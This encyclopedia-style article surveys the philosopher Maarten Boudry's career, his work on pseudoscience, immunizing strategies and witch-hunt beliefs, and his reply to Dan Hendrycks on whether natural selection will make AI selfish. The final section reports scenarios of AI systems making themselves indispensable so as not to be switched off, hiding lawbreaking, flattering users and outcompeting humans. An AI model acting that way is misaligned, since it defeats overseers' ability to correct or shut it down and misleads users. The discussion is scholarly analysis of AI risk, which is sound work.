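# Maarten Boudry: philosopher of pseudoscience, Flemish essayist and writer on AI risk

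## Career at Ghent University and role as a public essayist

Maarten Boudry (born 15 August 1984 in Moorslede, Belgium) is a Belgian philosopher of science who spent most of his academic career at Ghent University and who writes essays and popular books, mainly in Dutch. He made his name with work on the boundary between science and pseudoscience and on how belief systems survive criticism. Since 2023 he has also written about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI systems will kill on a vast scale or permanently take control from humans. He argues that AI systems will not turn selfish or power-hungry unless they start to evolve outside human control.

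### Training and posts

Boudry decided to study in Ghent before he had chosen a subject. He recalled in *How to Hijack a University* (2026) that Leuven struck him as a stuffy Catholic institution, while Ghent was secular and liberal. In his first year he studied music composition at the Ghent conservatory alongside philosophy, then dropped music. He preferred the Anglo-Saxon tradition of Ghent's philosophers, which was close to logic and the sciences, to the continental philosophy that dominated in Leuven.

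According to the CV on his website, Boudry took his master's in philosophy at Ghent between 2002 and 2006. His thesis, *De naakte keizers van de psychoanalyse* ("The Naked Emperors of Psychoanalysis"), won a prize from SKEPP, the Flemish sceptics' association. In it he classed psychoanalysis as a pseudoscience and described the "immunizing strategies" its followers used to withstand criticism. After a postgraduate year in logic and the history and philosophy of science, he held a doctoral fellowship from the FWO, the Flemish public research fund, from October 2007 to September 2011. He defended his dissertation on pseudoscience, *Here be dragons. Exploring the hinterland of science*, on 15 March 2011.

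Boudry's supervisor was Johan Braeckman, a philosopher keenly interested in evolutionary biology. Braeckman's research group, The Moral Brain, practised naturalism: its members saw no firm border between philosophy and science and used empirical methods wherever these helped. Some ran their own experiments on moral judgment or aesthetic preference. This training shows in nearly everything Boudry has written since. When he writes about religion, conspiracy theories or AI, he tends to ask what is being copied, what survives, and who or what does the selecting.

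He held a second FWO fellowship, this time postdoctoral, from October 2011 to September 2017. He then worked for eleven weeks at Leuven, the university he had turned down as a student, and returned to Ghent as a postdoctoral researcher in March 2019.

In between, he visited Massimo Pigliucci, a biologist turned philosopher, in New York in 2009 and 2010. They later edited two volumes together, one on pseudoscience and one on scientism (the charge that someone trusts science with questions beyond its reach). Boudry spent almost six months of 2013 at the Konrad Lorenz Institute in Vienna. From February to July 2016 he worked at Tufts University with Daniel Dennett, the American philosopher who applied Darwinian reasoning to minds and cultures. In the spring of 2017 he worked in Budapest with Dan Sperber, a French anthropologist and cognitive scientist. Dennett and Sperber disagreed about how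 culture spreads. Dennett defended Richard Dawkins's notion of the meme, a unit of culture that people copy from one another, whereas Sperber held that people mostly reconstruct ideas in their own heads and seldom strictly copy them. Boudry took up this disagreement in *Replicate after reading* (2018). His profile on the Flemish research portal, *Maarten Boudry* at researchportal.be, lists it among 89 publications.

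From October to December 2023, Boudry was a fellow of Roots of Progress, an American organisation that supports writers on technological and economic progress. At the end of 2024 he spent six weeks at the WZB, a social science institute in Berlin.

His last contract at Ghent ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. It was for a half-time research post without tenure, as he explained that summer to his friend Jerry Coyne, an American biologist, who published the explanation on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in *Maarten Boudry's job at the University of Ghent endangered* (2025). It is unclear what post, if any, he has held since. *Ghent University under fire for appointing US philosopher* (2026), in The Brussels Times, reported that his term had ended and that he would be replaced by Nathan Cofnas, an American whose writings on race had made the appointment controversial. The article gave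 no new position for Boudry. In December 2026 the masthead of his website described him as "philosopher and author" and mentioned no university.

Coyne wrote in *Maarten Boudry on the policing of academia* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) that Boudry lost his position because he was outspoken. The dates only weakly support this, since Boudry had told Coyne months earlier that his contract would stop at the end of the year, so it expired on schedule. It is harder to know whether a less controversial researcher would have received another contract. Boudry believes that his views on Israel have made it impossible for him to get a permanent post at Ghent, and no statement from the university confirms or refutes that.

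In *How to Hijack a University*, Boudry describes the department's recent history as a decline. Braeckman's grant proposals, almost all on evolutionary topics, kept failing, the research group shrank, and Braeckman took early retirement. Boudry suspects that ideology influenced the reviewers but concedes that this is hard to prove, and his own proposals did win funding. His most concrete example is from 2025. His colleague Bouke de Vries had assigned a paper that treated demography and migration as possible threats to liberal societies. After students complained, the department's educational committee condemned the classroom discussion as a "serious error of judgment". Boudry and De Vries then wrote a critical reply to the paper, published in *Nations and Nationalism*, to show that one could argue with it instead of banning it. The essay, subtitled "Confessions of a Disillusioned Academic",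 is the account of a participant with a grievance.

### The Etienne Vermeersch Chair

From October 2019 to October 2023, Boudry was the first holder of the Etienne Vermeersch Chair, a temporary chair in critical thinking at Ghent. The chair honours the moral philosopher Etienne Vermeersch (1934–2019), who spent five years with the Jesuits before he became an atheist. Vermeersch debated often in public and helped to bring about Belgium's laws on abortion and euthanasia. In 2008, a hundred prominent Flemings chose him as the most influential intellectual in Flanders.

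The chair also gave him a public platform. researchportal.be lists him as a member of the Ghent University Museum for almost exactly the same four years, which suggests that the university saw the chair partly as outreach. He gave opening lectures for a general audience, and devoted the second, during the COVID-19 pandemic, to conspiracy theories. The university's magazine, Durf Denken, covered it in *Maarten Boudry focusses on conspiracy thinking in opening lecture*. Boudry mainly argued that anyone, paranoid or not, can fall for a conspiracy theory, because of how the human brain works and because the theories themselves are attractive. He did not want to lump all critics of the pandemic measures together with conspiracy theorists, though he thought the line could blur. For example, someone who believes that vaccines have far more side effects than the government admits must also believe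 that somebody is covering this up. He advised people to treat their own views with the same suspicion, which in his experience conspiracy theorists rarely do.

Boudry says the appointment caused an outcry in the Flemish media. He was already controversial for his views on Islam, migration and climate policy.

### The Maundy hoax

In 2011, the year of his doctorate and long before he held a chair, Boudry caused a smaller stir among theologians with a conference abstract that he intended to be meaningless. He modeled it on the hoax by the physicist Alan Sokal, who in 1996 had persuaded a cultural studies journal to print a parody of its own style. Boudry titled the abstract "The Paradoxes of Darwinian Disorder. Towards an Ontological Reaffirmation of Order and Transcendence". He signed it Robert A. Maundy, an anagram of his name, and gave his affiliation as the nonexistent College of the Holy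 Cross in Reno, Nevada. A typical line reads "dis-order dissolves into the manifestations of order transcending the materialist realm". One phrase was a real quotation from the American theologian John Haught.

Two conferences accepted the abstract. One was "The Future of Creation Order", a meeting of Christian philosophers at the VU University in Amsterdam, which printed it in its programme book. The other was a conference of the Centre of Theology and Philosophy in Nottingham. Boudry told Coyne about the prank in September 2012, and Coyne published the full text on Why Evolution Is True in *A Sokal-style hoax by an anti-religious philosopher* (2012). Several Dutch newspapers with Protestant roots reported the story within days.

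Gerrit Glas, who had presided over the Amsterdam conference, replied that the organisers had found the text odd and had hesitated for a long time before giving Maundy the benefit of the doubt. He admitted that he should have been more critical, but added in his defence that texts in process theology, negative theology and postmodernism are often inscrutable. Taede Smedes, a philosopher of religion at Nijmegen, thought the stunt unworthy of an academic. He was equally critical of the organisers, saying that anyone who made an effort with the opening sentences would see at once that they were incomprehensible nonsense. The Canadian theologian Randal Rauser welcomed the hoax. In *Is theology baloney* (2012), he blamed continental philosophy and maintained that no conference with the standards of analytic philosophy would have accepted such a proposal.

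Coyne concluded that conference organisers either do not read what they accept or mistake obscurity for depth. Glas's reply partly supports the second explanation, since his committee had noticed the abstract's obscurity but accepted it as normal in the genre. Beyond this the hoax proves little. Conference abstracts get far lighter scrutiny than journal articles, organisers often want to encourage unknown speakers, and Boudry sent no equivalent nonsense to conferences in other fields for comparison. He himself told a Dutch magazine that the hoax was primarily a satirical prank, an exercise in grammatically correct nonsense.

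### Books, newspapers and debates

At the time of the hoax, Boudry's public work was mostly about religion and the paranormal. He helped found Het Denkgelag, which organises sceptical conferences in Flanders, and he debated believers on stage. In a 2012 debate with the Christian philosopher Emanuel Rutten, he granted that nobody can rule out the existence of God, then said the same of the Loch Ness monster. He then invented an all-knowing unicorn that knows God does not exist.

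His first book for a general audience was *De ongelovige Thomas heeft een punt* ("Doubting Thomas Has a Point", 2011), a guide to critical thinking written with Braeckman. It challenges pseudoscience, superstition and religious claims, and tries to explain why people hold on to such beliefs. The Flemish liberal think tank Liberales named it book of the year, and it was shortlisted for the Socrates Wisselbeker, a Dutch prize for philosophy books. In *Illusies voor gevorderden* ("Illusions for the Advanced", 2015) he argued that truth is always better than a comforting illusion.

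Boudry published two more books in 2019. *Alles wat in dit boek staat is waar (en andere denkfouten)* ("Everything in This Book Is True (and Other Fallacies)"), written with the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, continued his work on errors of reasoning. *Waarom de wereld niet naar de knoppen gaat* ("Why Things Are Not Falling Apart") defended progress and marked a shift in his public writing from false beliefs about ghosts and gods to those about the state of the world. He wrote a book on the pandemic, *Eerste hulp bij pandemie* ("First Aid for a Pandemic", 2021), with the journalist Joël De Ceulaer.

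*Het verraad aan de verlichting* ("The Betrayal of the Enlightenment", 2025) is the most combative of the series. Its subtitle calls for a new progress movement, and universities are among its targets. In *Filosoof Maarten Boudry*, an interview about the book on the Dutch opinion site Wynia's Week, he complained that a radical, intolerant minority posing as progressive has imposed its will on academic life. He had made a similar charge earlier in the newspaper *De Standaard*, urging universities to throw off a "woke" straitjacket that led them to condemn Israel and the West as colonisers. The rector of the VUB, the Dutch-speaking free university of Brussels, replied in the same newspaper three days later. The rector wrote that no university should be neutral about human rights but that it can be objective, and that the description of Israel as an occupying and colonising power came from research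 and from EU and United Nations reports, not from an ideology. The rector also objected that Boudry had criticised Belgian universities mostly on the basis of events in the United States.

Boudry's journalism has appeared well beyond Flanders. *Maarten Boudry*, a profile by the speakers' bureau Read My Lips, lists *De Standaard*, *De Morgen* and *Knack* in Belgium and *NRC Handelsblad* and *de Volkskrant* in the Netherlands. The Breakthrough Institute's *Maarten Boudry* adds *The New York Times*, *The Independent*, *Le Point* and *Die Welt*. His most visible writing in English has been for the online magazine *Quillette*. Zoe Booth of *Quillette* interviewed him in *The Biggest Taboo in Academia* (2025) and remarked that his pieces there had ranged from underpopulation to climate change before he turned to Israel.

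### Growth and nuclear power

Boudry accepts climate science but disagrees with much of the environmental movement about the remedy. He told Ghent University's magazine that the goal must be zero carbon emissions, "Not 'a bit less', but zero". But he rejects degrowth, the proposal that rich countries should deliberately shrink their production and consumption. He has argued on Human Progress, a website of the libertarian Cato Institute, that economic growth will bring an abundant future and that calls for degrowth could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Presumably he means that a society that gives up on growth also gives up the wealth and inventions that could have solved its problems, and so ends up with the scarcity it feared.

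Nuclear power is central to his alternative. In 2022 he published *Ethics of nuclear energy in times of climate change* with the philosopher Simon Friederich, later his co-author on AI. They start from the standard view of climate change as a collective action problem. Each country pays the full cost of cutting its own emissions, while the benefit goes to the whole world and largely to people not yet born, so every country is tempted to leave the effort to others. They argue that an energy policy should therefore be judged by whether it makes a timely end to fossil fuels more likely under those conditions. From studies that model whole energy systems, they conclude that many countries would do better with an energy mix that includes nuclear plants than with one that doesn't, and that investing in nuclear energy is then a moral duty. Waste and accidents do not seem to them serious enough to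 overturn this conclusion, but the spread of nuclear weapons might be.

The most serious challenge to Boudry's optimism about growth comes from advocates of degrowth. *Is Green Growth Possible?* (2019), a general critique of green growth by the anthropologist Jason Hickel and the ecological economist Giorgos Kallis, found no evidence that the world economy can keep growing while its total use of resources falls. Hickel and Kallis accepted that emissions can fall while an economy grows, but thought it highly unlikely that they would fall fast enough to keep warming below 1.5 or 2 degrees. Several rich countries have cut their emissions while growing, so the dispute over emissions is about how fast they can fall. That is awkward for Boudry, because nuclear plants in Europe and the United States have lately taken well over a decade to build. His case is stronger if one doubts, as he does, that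 voters anywhere would tolerate a planned contraction for long enough to matter.

### The dispute over Israel and Gaza

Boudry accepts that the Israeli army has committed war crimes in Gaza but denies that it has committed genocide, which in his view requires an intention to exterminate a people. He restated this position with the historian Joël Kotek in *Een tegengeluid over het g-woord in De Standaard* (Boudry, 2026). In July 2025 four emeritus professors at Ghent wrote to the rector and the rector-elect that he was distorting the truth and denying a genocide. They asked the university's board to impress on him the importance of "an objective approach to humanitarian problems" in his teaching and publications. They named no penalty, but Boudry took the letter as a demand for discipline. He served out his contract. Petra De Sutter became rector that September amid protests over Israel, as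 reported in Belga News Agency's *UGent academics disrupt university's opening ceremony with demand for Israeli boycott*. She told *De Morgen* that research which sets out to show that there is no genocide in Gaza crosses a line. In *Academische vrijheid?*, published in the weekly *Knack*, the public law professors Lemmens and Vrielink (2025) objected that her statement misunderstood the essence of academic freedom. They granted that there were strong arguments for calling the events a genocide and that a large and growing group of academics did so.

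## Pseudoscience and how belief systems protect themselves

Among philosophers, Boudry is known more for his work on pseudoscience than for these disputes. Pseudosciences are doctrines that their followers present as science but that lack scientific standing. Philosophers call the question of what separates science from pseudoscience the demarcation problem, and most had long since lost interest in it when Boudry began his doctorate in 2007.

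### Popper's test and Laudan's objection

The Austrian-British philosopher Karl Popper gave the question its modern form in 1934, when he proposed that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it must rule out some observation that people could in principle make. His model of such a theory was Einstein's general relativity, which implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight by a definite amount. Astronomers could have measured a different amount during the eclipse of 1919. By contrast, Popper could think of no human behaviour that Sigmund Freud's followers could not explain.

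The American philosopher Larry Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, argued that this test and every other one fail. He first set out three requirements for a good criterion. It must get the clear cases right, so that physics comes out as science, it must pick out something that makes science more credible than its rivals, and it must state conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. With only a necessary condition, one could show that astrology is not a science but never that physics is, and with only a sufficient condition, one could never show that a field is not a science.

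Popper's falsifiability test is too permissive. A believer in a flat Earth passes it by naming an observation that would change his mind. Worse, any claim that scientists have already refuted passes automatically, because only falsifiable claims can be refuted. Laudan called the result a "toothless wonder". If science instead consists of well-tested claims, then a physicist's new and untested idea does not count as science, but a carpenter's knowledge that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint does.

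Laudan concluded that the activities people call science probably share no feature that makes them all credible. He wanted philosophers to drop the word "pseudo-science" and ask instead how good the evidence for a claim is. Several American states had recently ordered schools to teach "creation science" alongside evolution, and Laudan thought most such doctrines were testable and had failed their tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science*, work on demarcation waned after his paper and revived only much later.

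### Boudry's reply, and his change of mind

Pigliucci and Boudry contributed to that revival with *Philosophy of Pseudoscience* (2013), a collection of essays subtitled "Reconsidering the Demarcation Problem". Its contributors disagreed about how to address the problem. Pigliucci thought philosophers could clarify the concept without necessary and sufficient conditions. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thought a strict definition was possible if each discipline supplemented it with its own criteria.

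Boudry's chapter *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error* (2013) splits the demarcation problem in two. The "territorial" problem is where science ends and philosophy, history or everyday reasoning begins. Boudry thinks this hardly matters and compares it to separating the flour from the sugar in a cake. Scientists rely on philosophical assumptions, philosophers use scientific findings, and someone fixing a car tests hypotheses much as a scientist does. The "normative" problem is which doctrines deserve belief and which are only presented as deserving it. Science and pseudoscience are not mixed in the same way, because no genuine science depends on a pseudoscience for its justification.

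Boudry accuses Laudan of sliding between normative and territorial complaints. Laudan rejected falsifiability because it lets in nonsense, which is a normative complaint. He then rejected well-testedness because it lets in sound claims from outside science, such as the claim that Francis Bacon did not write Shakespeare's plays. That complaint is territorial, and it should not trouble anyone who wants to keep out nonsense. To exclude refuted doctrines like young-earth creationism, Boudry would also require a theory to have survived repeated attempts to falsify it.

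The accusation is fair, but the proposed fix is less convincing because it would exclude the physicist's untested idea, a case Laudan had already raised. He had also granted that people can tell well-founded beliefs from unfounded ones. The remaining dispute is whether "pseudoscience" means anything more than "badly supported".

Boudry starts from Hansson's definition, under which a pseudoscience deals with a matter within science in the broad sense, lacks adequate support, and has main proponents who try to create the impression that it is adequately supported. Unlike good scientists, people who defend such a doctrine must constantly explain away evidence against it. Boudry therefore expects astrologers, creationists and parapsychologists to use similar tricks, even though their subjects have nothing in common. He grants that borderline cases exist but denies that they make the distinction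 between science and pseudoscience useless. His title refers to a Norse myth in which Loki bets his head and loses, but keeps it by insisting that nobody can say exactly where the head stops and the neck begins.

He applied the same reasoning against some of his allies. The American National Academy of Sciences had declared that science cannot deal with supernatural causes. This would make intelligent design, the doctrine that a designer shaped living things, unscientific by definition. Boudry replied that researchers have tested supernatural claims, such as the claim that prayer heals the sick. In his view, intelligent design is a pseudoscience because its advocates refuse to say how the designer worked or what he wanted, so no observation could contradict their claims.

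In 2013 Boudry defended normative demarcation as the genuine version of Popper's question and called it tractable. In *Diagnosing Pseudoscience* (2020, published in a journal in 2022), he wrote that the demarcation problem leads to a dead end, and in the subtitle he recommended "getting rid" of it. He kept Hansson's definition and the distinction between territorial and normative questions, but he made imitation central. He argued that pseudosciences are counterfeits of science, recognisable by the methods their defenders use to make them look genuine, and he distinguished them from other failures in science, such as fraud and careless research. He had sketched this "symptomatic" approach a year earlier in *Diagnosing pseudoscience in real life* (2019), a tribute to Hansson. In *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience* (2025), Hansson argued that the metaphor of demarcation had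 hampered the whole discussion.

A doctor can likewise diagnose measles without a general definition of health. But to call something a counterfeit, one must first know that the real thing is missing, and that requires examining the evidence, as Laudan recommended. Boudry's approach is more useful for explaining how a doctrine without good evidence keeps its followers. He and Pigliucci returned to the territorial question in their second collection, *Science Unlimited?* (2017), on whether some people expect too much of science.

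### Turning a denial into a confirmation

Boudry had catalogued these methods in his dissertation, *Here be Dragons* (2011), in a chapter based on a paper with Braeckman. They defined an immunizing strategy as an argument that people bring in from outside a belief system to protect it from criticism or contrary evidence. When the protection is part of the belief system itself, they called it an "epistemic defense mechanism". They admitted that the two are hard to separate, because an excuse that believers repeat long enough becomes part of the doctrine. In practice, the first term can cover both.

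One of their simpler examples is that Jehovah's Witnesses who had expected Christ to return in 1873 or 1874 later taught that he had returned invisibly. Another is that some parapsychologists hold that the presence of sceptics cancels psychic powers. On this view, experiments fail whenever somebody watches closely, which is also what would happen if there were no such powers.

Psychoanalysis can deflect objections in several ways. Suppose an analyst tells a patient that he has a repressed hatred of his father. If the patient agrees, the analyst can count this as confirmation. If he denies it, the analyst can appeal to Freud's theory that the mind keeps forbidden wishes out of consciousness and resists their discovery, which makes a denial just what one should expect. Freud answered outside critics in the same way, saying that they had repressions of their own and that their arguments were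 resistance in disguise. He also held that many people have the same repressed wishes but never fall ill. To explain why, he introduced a "quantitative factor", an amount of sexual energy that nobody could measure and that, as he conceded, one could infer only after the illness had appeared.

Elementary probability shows where this goes wrong. The patient's denial supports the analyst only if people with the repressed wish deny it more often than people without it:

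P(denial | wish) > P(denial | no wish)

If that is true, however, agreement must count against the analyst, because people with the wish agree less often than people without it. An analyst may count one of the two answers in his favour, but not both. To find out which, he would need a way to tell who has the wish without relying on his own interpretation.

Scientists protect their theories as well, and Boudry accepts that they often should. Nobody can test a theory on its own, so when a prediction fails, the fault may lie in some other assumption. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the laws and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. They calculated where it had to be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to the place Le Verrier had given. Le Verrier later proposed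 another planet, Vulcan, to explain a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for it, but it did not exist. Both times Le Verrier risked being wrong by saying where to look, whereas an analyst who attributes a denial to resistance takes no such risk.

Boudry concedes that this is a matter of degree and that there is often no clear point at which defending a theory becomes unreasonable. Laudan, writing about creationism, and the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, writing about psychoanalysis, had earlier objected that critics who call a doctrine unfalsifiable blame it for its followers' stubbornness. On their view, Freud's hypotheses might be testable even if Freudians ignore the results. Boudry agrees that one can test some of them in isolation, but he thinks that in practice nobody can say where the doctrine stops and its defence starts, since disguised resistance follows directly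 from Freud's picture of a divided mind. This argument works better for psychoanalysis than for astrology, where, as Boudry and Braeckman admit, nothing in the theory obliges anyone to write vague horoscopes.

### Beliefs that spread at their carriers' expense

Boudry doubts that anyone usually planned immunizing strategies, however cunning they look, because believers are mostly sincere. He therefore looked for an explanation in cultural evolution, the change of beliefs, practices and tools through variation, copying and selective survival. Doctrines that happened to acquire good defences would outlast those that did not, even if nobody understood why. In *The scam of pseudoscience* (2018), he, Braeckman and their colleague Stefaan Blancke suggested asking how the beliefs themselves benefit, instead of how the people who hold or sell them do.

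That question comes from Richard Dawkins, who argued that memes, like genes, can spread because they are good at spreading, whether or not they help their carriers. An obvious worry is that talk of memes having their own interests is only a manner of speaking. In *Parasites of the Mind*, Boudry and Hofhuis (2018) took up the philosopher Ruth Millikan's challenge to explain how a piece of culture could acquire a purpose that conflicts with the purposes of the people who carry it. They rejected the idea that all culture consists of selfish memes, and they refused to call a practice parasitic merely because it is bad for biological reproduction. Contraception, for instance, leaves people with fewer children, but that is why they use it. They argued that the best candidates for cultural parasites are certain systems of false belief, and they used the persecution of witches as their test case.

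Steije Hofhuis, a historian at Utrecht University, set out the case with Boudry at greater length in *'Viral' Hunts?* (2019). Between about 1430 and 1750, Europeans killed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft. Fear of harmful magic was much older. What was new was a combination of beliefs that took shape in the western Alps in the fifteenth century, and each of them helped one trial lead to others:

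- Witches made a pact with the Devil, so any suspect was part of a larger plot.
- They met at secret gatherings called sabbats, so each had seen accomplices whom she could name.
- They flew there at night, so the accomplices could live far away.
- Their crime was exceptional, so courts could set aside the usual limits on torture, and tortured suspects gave names.

The persecution around Trier, in western Germany, in about 1590 shows how this worked. Interrogators in earlier trials had usually settled for up to 20 names from each suspect, but one suspect there gave 60. The accusations reached the city's elite. Dietrich Flade, the head of the university, had supervised witch trials himself before he became one of the hundreds who died at the stake.

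The combination works so well that many scholars looked for a designer. The anthropologist Marvin Harris thought that the ruling classes had used witches to divert the anger of the poor. Others suspected a campaign by men against women, or by judges after money. According to Hofhuis and Boudry, specialists have largely abandoned these explanations. The persecutors' papers show fear but no hidden plan. About a quarter of the victims were men, women often made the accusations, and the trials were expensive and seldom enriched the persecutors. The hunts also tended to tear communities apart, although some anthropologists had supposed that they united them.

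Hofhuis and Boudry conclude that nobody designed the system. Ideas about witches varied, and the versions that happened to produce more trials also produced more confessions, more fear and more believers. These versions accumulated over generations. They stress that the "selfishness" is a metaphor, because culture has no mind or will.

This explains how a practice can look designed when it benefits nobody, which the older theories could not explain. It is harder to show that selection among competing versions took place. English courts, which seldom used torture, had fewer chain reactions than German ones, as one would expect from the theory, but a historian could explain that by legal procedure alone. The philosopher Mary Midgley had used the witch hunts as an example of how little memes explain, and insisted that one must look at what people believed and intended. Hofhuis and Boudry agree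 that one must start there, but they think the persecutors' intentions cannot account for the overall shape of the witch hunts.

### Copying, reconstruction and domesticated culture

Dan Sperber and like-minded critics doubt that culture spreads by copying. Natural selection works only if offspring resemble their parents closely enough for small advantages to build up, but two people's ideas can be alike without one having copied the other. Laughter, for example, spreads through a room because the sound triggers a response people already have, not because they learn to laugh from their neighbours. Sperber thinks much of culture works like this. A listener picks up a few cues and rebuilds the story from what he already knows and expects, so retellings drift towards forms that people find natural. On this view, witch stories may have been alike because people across Europe shared the same fears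 of magic, female sexuality and the Devil.

Sperber's objection is only partly convincing for the witch trials. The common fears were older than the great hunts, so they cannot by themselves explain why the new combination appeared when it did. Confessions matched because interrogators asked leading questions under torture, so in effect the courts did the copying. Hofhuis and Boudry also point out that Darwinian reasoning requires only that variants are passed on and that some spread better than others, so it does not need genes or anything like them. They acknowledge large regional differences in what people believed about witches but maintain that the main ideas were consistent enough. The objection is more serious for folk tales or religious ideas that people pass on by word of mouth.

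Dennett sided with Boudry in *Comment on Boudry* (2018), a reply to Boudry's *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers* (2018). He compared harmful memes to the lancet fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat it. The fluke benefits from the ant's behaviour without understanding anything, and Dennett saw no reason why a meme could not evolve to do the same.

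But Dennett also distinguished culture that evolved blindly from culture that people have deliberately shaped, as scientists and engineers do when they discard some ideas and improve others. He likened the deliberately shaped kind to domesticated animals. A farmer decides which cows breed, so cows come to have traits that suit the farmer. Selection continues, but someone with foresight directs it. Most culture lies somewhere in between. Physicists pass on E=mc² because it is true and useful, whereas most people who wear it on a T-shirt have only a vague idea of what it means. Witch beliefs evolved with little deliberate shaping. Boudry later based his argument about AI on the same distinction.

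### Are conspiracy theories suspect as a type?

The witch hunters' belief in a secret network of enemies who hid their crimes was a conspiracy theory. Boudry holds that such theories deserve suspicion as a type, because they all have the same built-in defence. As he explained in *Here be Dragons*, a conspiracy theorist treats gaps in the official account as traces of the plot. If the evidence supports the official account, the theorist replies that competent conspirators would have planted it, and he dismisses critics as dupes or accomplices. Freud's argument from resistance has the same structure, with the unconscious in the role of the plotters. Boudry also considers such beliefs harmful, and he told Durf Denken during the pandemic that conspiracy thinking had "literally cost lives".

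Many philosophers who write on the subject reject this. They call themselves particularists and want people to judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence. Real conspirators do plant evidence and lie. Brian Keeley, whose 1999 article did much to start the debate, observed that anyone who strictly demanded falsifiability would have dropped the theories about Watergate and Iran-Contra too early. Particularists add that scientists also protect their theories against contrary evidence, as Boudry accepts, and they doubt that believers are as unreachable as he suggests. In an experiment that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024, short conversations with an AI that offered counter-evidence reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted.

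That result counts against the view that conspiracy theorists never listen, but it counts less against Boudry's point about the theories, since a believer may not use an excuse that his theory allows. The particularists are right, though, that suspecting a cover-up is not a mistake in itself, and that suspicion should be judged by what it leads to. In the Watergate affair it led to witnesses and tape recordings that others could check, much as Le Verrier's calculation led to Neptune. A theory looks far worse when its defenders have to count every investigator who finds nothing as another conspirator. Telling these cases apart requires following the evidence for a while, so Boudry's suspicion of conspiracy theories is a reasonable starting point but cannot settle any particular case.

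## Whether natural selection will make AI selfish

When Boudry took up AI in 2023, he asked much the same question he had asked about witch hunts, namely who or what does the selecting. That March, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argued that evolution will make AI systems selfish. Boudry wrote a reply with Simon Friederich, his co-author on nuclear energy. They posted a first version, *The Selfish Machine?* (2023), on 20 November, and Dennett discussed the paper with them that month. The journal *Philosophical Studies* published the final text by Boudry and Friederich (2024) the following September.

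The reply draws heavily on Boudry's earlier work. It applies his and Dennett's ideas about memes and domesticated culture to software, and it uses the nuclear industry as a test case. In a 2026 essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he called it strange that people who fear selfish AI give so little attention to natural selection, a proven way of producing selfish creatures. He and Friederich left aside the more common argument from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as survival and resources.

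### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, a male lion that kills a rival's cubs leaves more cubs of his own without knowing anything about heredity.

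Hendrycks took his conditions for natural selection from the American biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, different variants must spread at different rates (differential fitness), and later generations must resemble earlier ones (heredity). AI systems differ in their goals and abilities. Users adopt some and drop others. Developers build new systems from old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch they reuse designs and data. None of this requires genes, as one can see from the Price equation, a general formula for how the average level of a trait changes. If copies exactly resemble their originals, it reduces to

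change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness

Fitness here is the number of copies a variant leaves, and Cov is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies. Any trait with a positive covariance will spread, whatever the trait is and whoever does the copying.

Competition between firms and between states determines which traits spread. Suppose one company forbids its AI to break the law, while a rival only tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's system has more options, which will sometimes win it business, and other firms will imitate it or lose ground. Systems that make themselves indispensable will also last longer, because a company will more readily drop a system it can easily switch off than one that runs half its operations. A system can also spread by seeming useful, for instance by telling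 users what they want to hear. Hendrycks thinks developers have already traded safety for performance by replacing older programs, whose rules anyone could inspect, with neural networks that nobody fully understands.

Hendrycks doubts that the reasons animals evolve to help one another would lead AI to protect people. Animals return favours when they can expect something back, but a far more capable AI would need little from humans. Animals also help relatives, but AI systems would resemble each other more than they resemble us. Groups of cooperators beat groups of loners, but a group of AIs might do better without human members. A few careful developers could not prevent selfish AI from spreading, because less careful ones would still release selfish systems that outcompete theirs. An AI generation might last minutes, so this could happen fast. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global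 coordination could stop the competition.

### Blind selection and domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that these are minimal conditions that very different processes can meet. To compare such processes, they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces", which place evolving populations along several dimensions. These include how faithfully individuals copy themselves, whether small changes in design bring small changes in success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A population can be a textbook case of Darwinian evolution or a marginal one. The cells in a growing body are a marginal case, because they multiply at different rates but mostly not because some are fitter than others.

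AI development is far from a textbook case of natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so lines of descent mix. Engineers make large leaps, while evolution mostly takes small steps. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide which systems to build, keep and release.

Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it matters little to biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree about the theory but accuse him of shifting between two meanings of "natural selection". Hendrycks uses Lewontin's broad meaning to show that AI systems evolve, then predicts selfishness from what evolution does in the wild, where nobody chooses which variants reproduce. The Price equation helps show why the accusation is fair. It implies that traits that help variants spread will become more common, but not that selfishness is one of them.

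Dogs are Boudry and Friederich's main counterexample. For many generations, breeders favoured meek and obedient dogs and killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates just as wolves do, but many breeds became less selfish. They therefore define domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are at best half domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems were fully domesticated when the paper came out, since OpenAI decided to build GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing in the wild and copying itself.

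They stress that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. But domestication does rule out a process that favours selfishness regardless of what people want.

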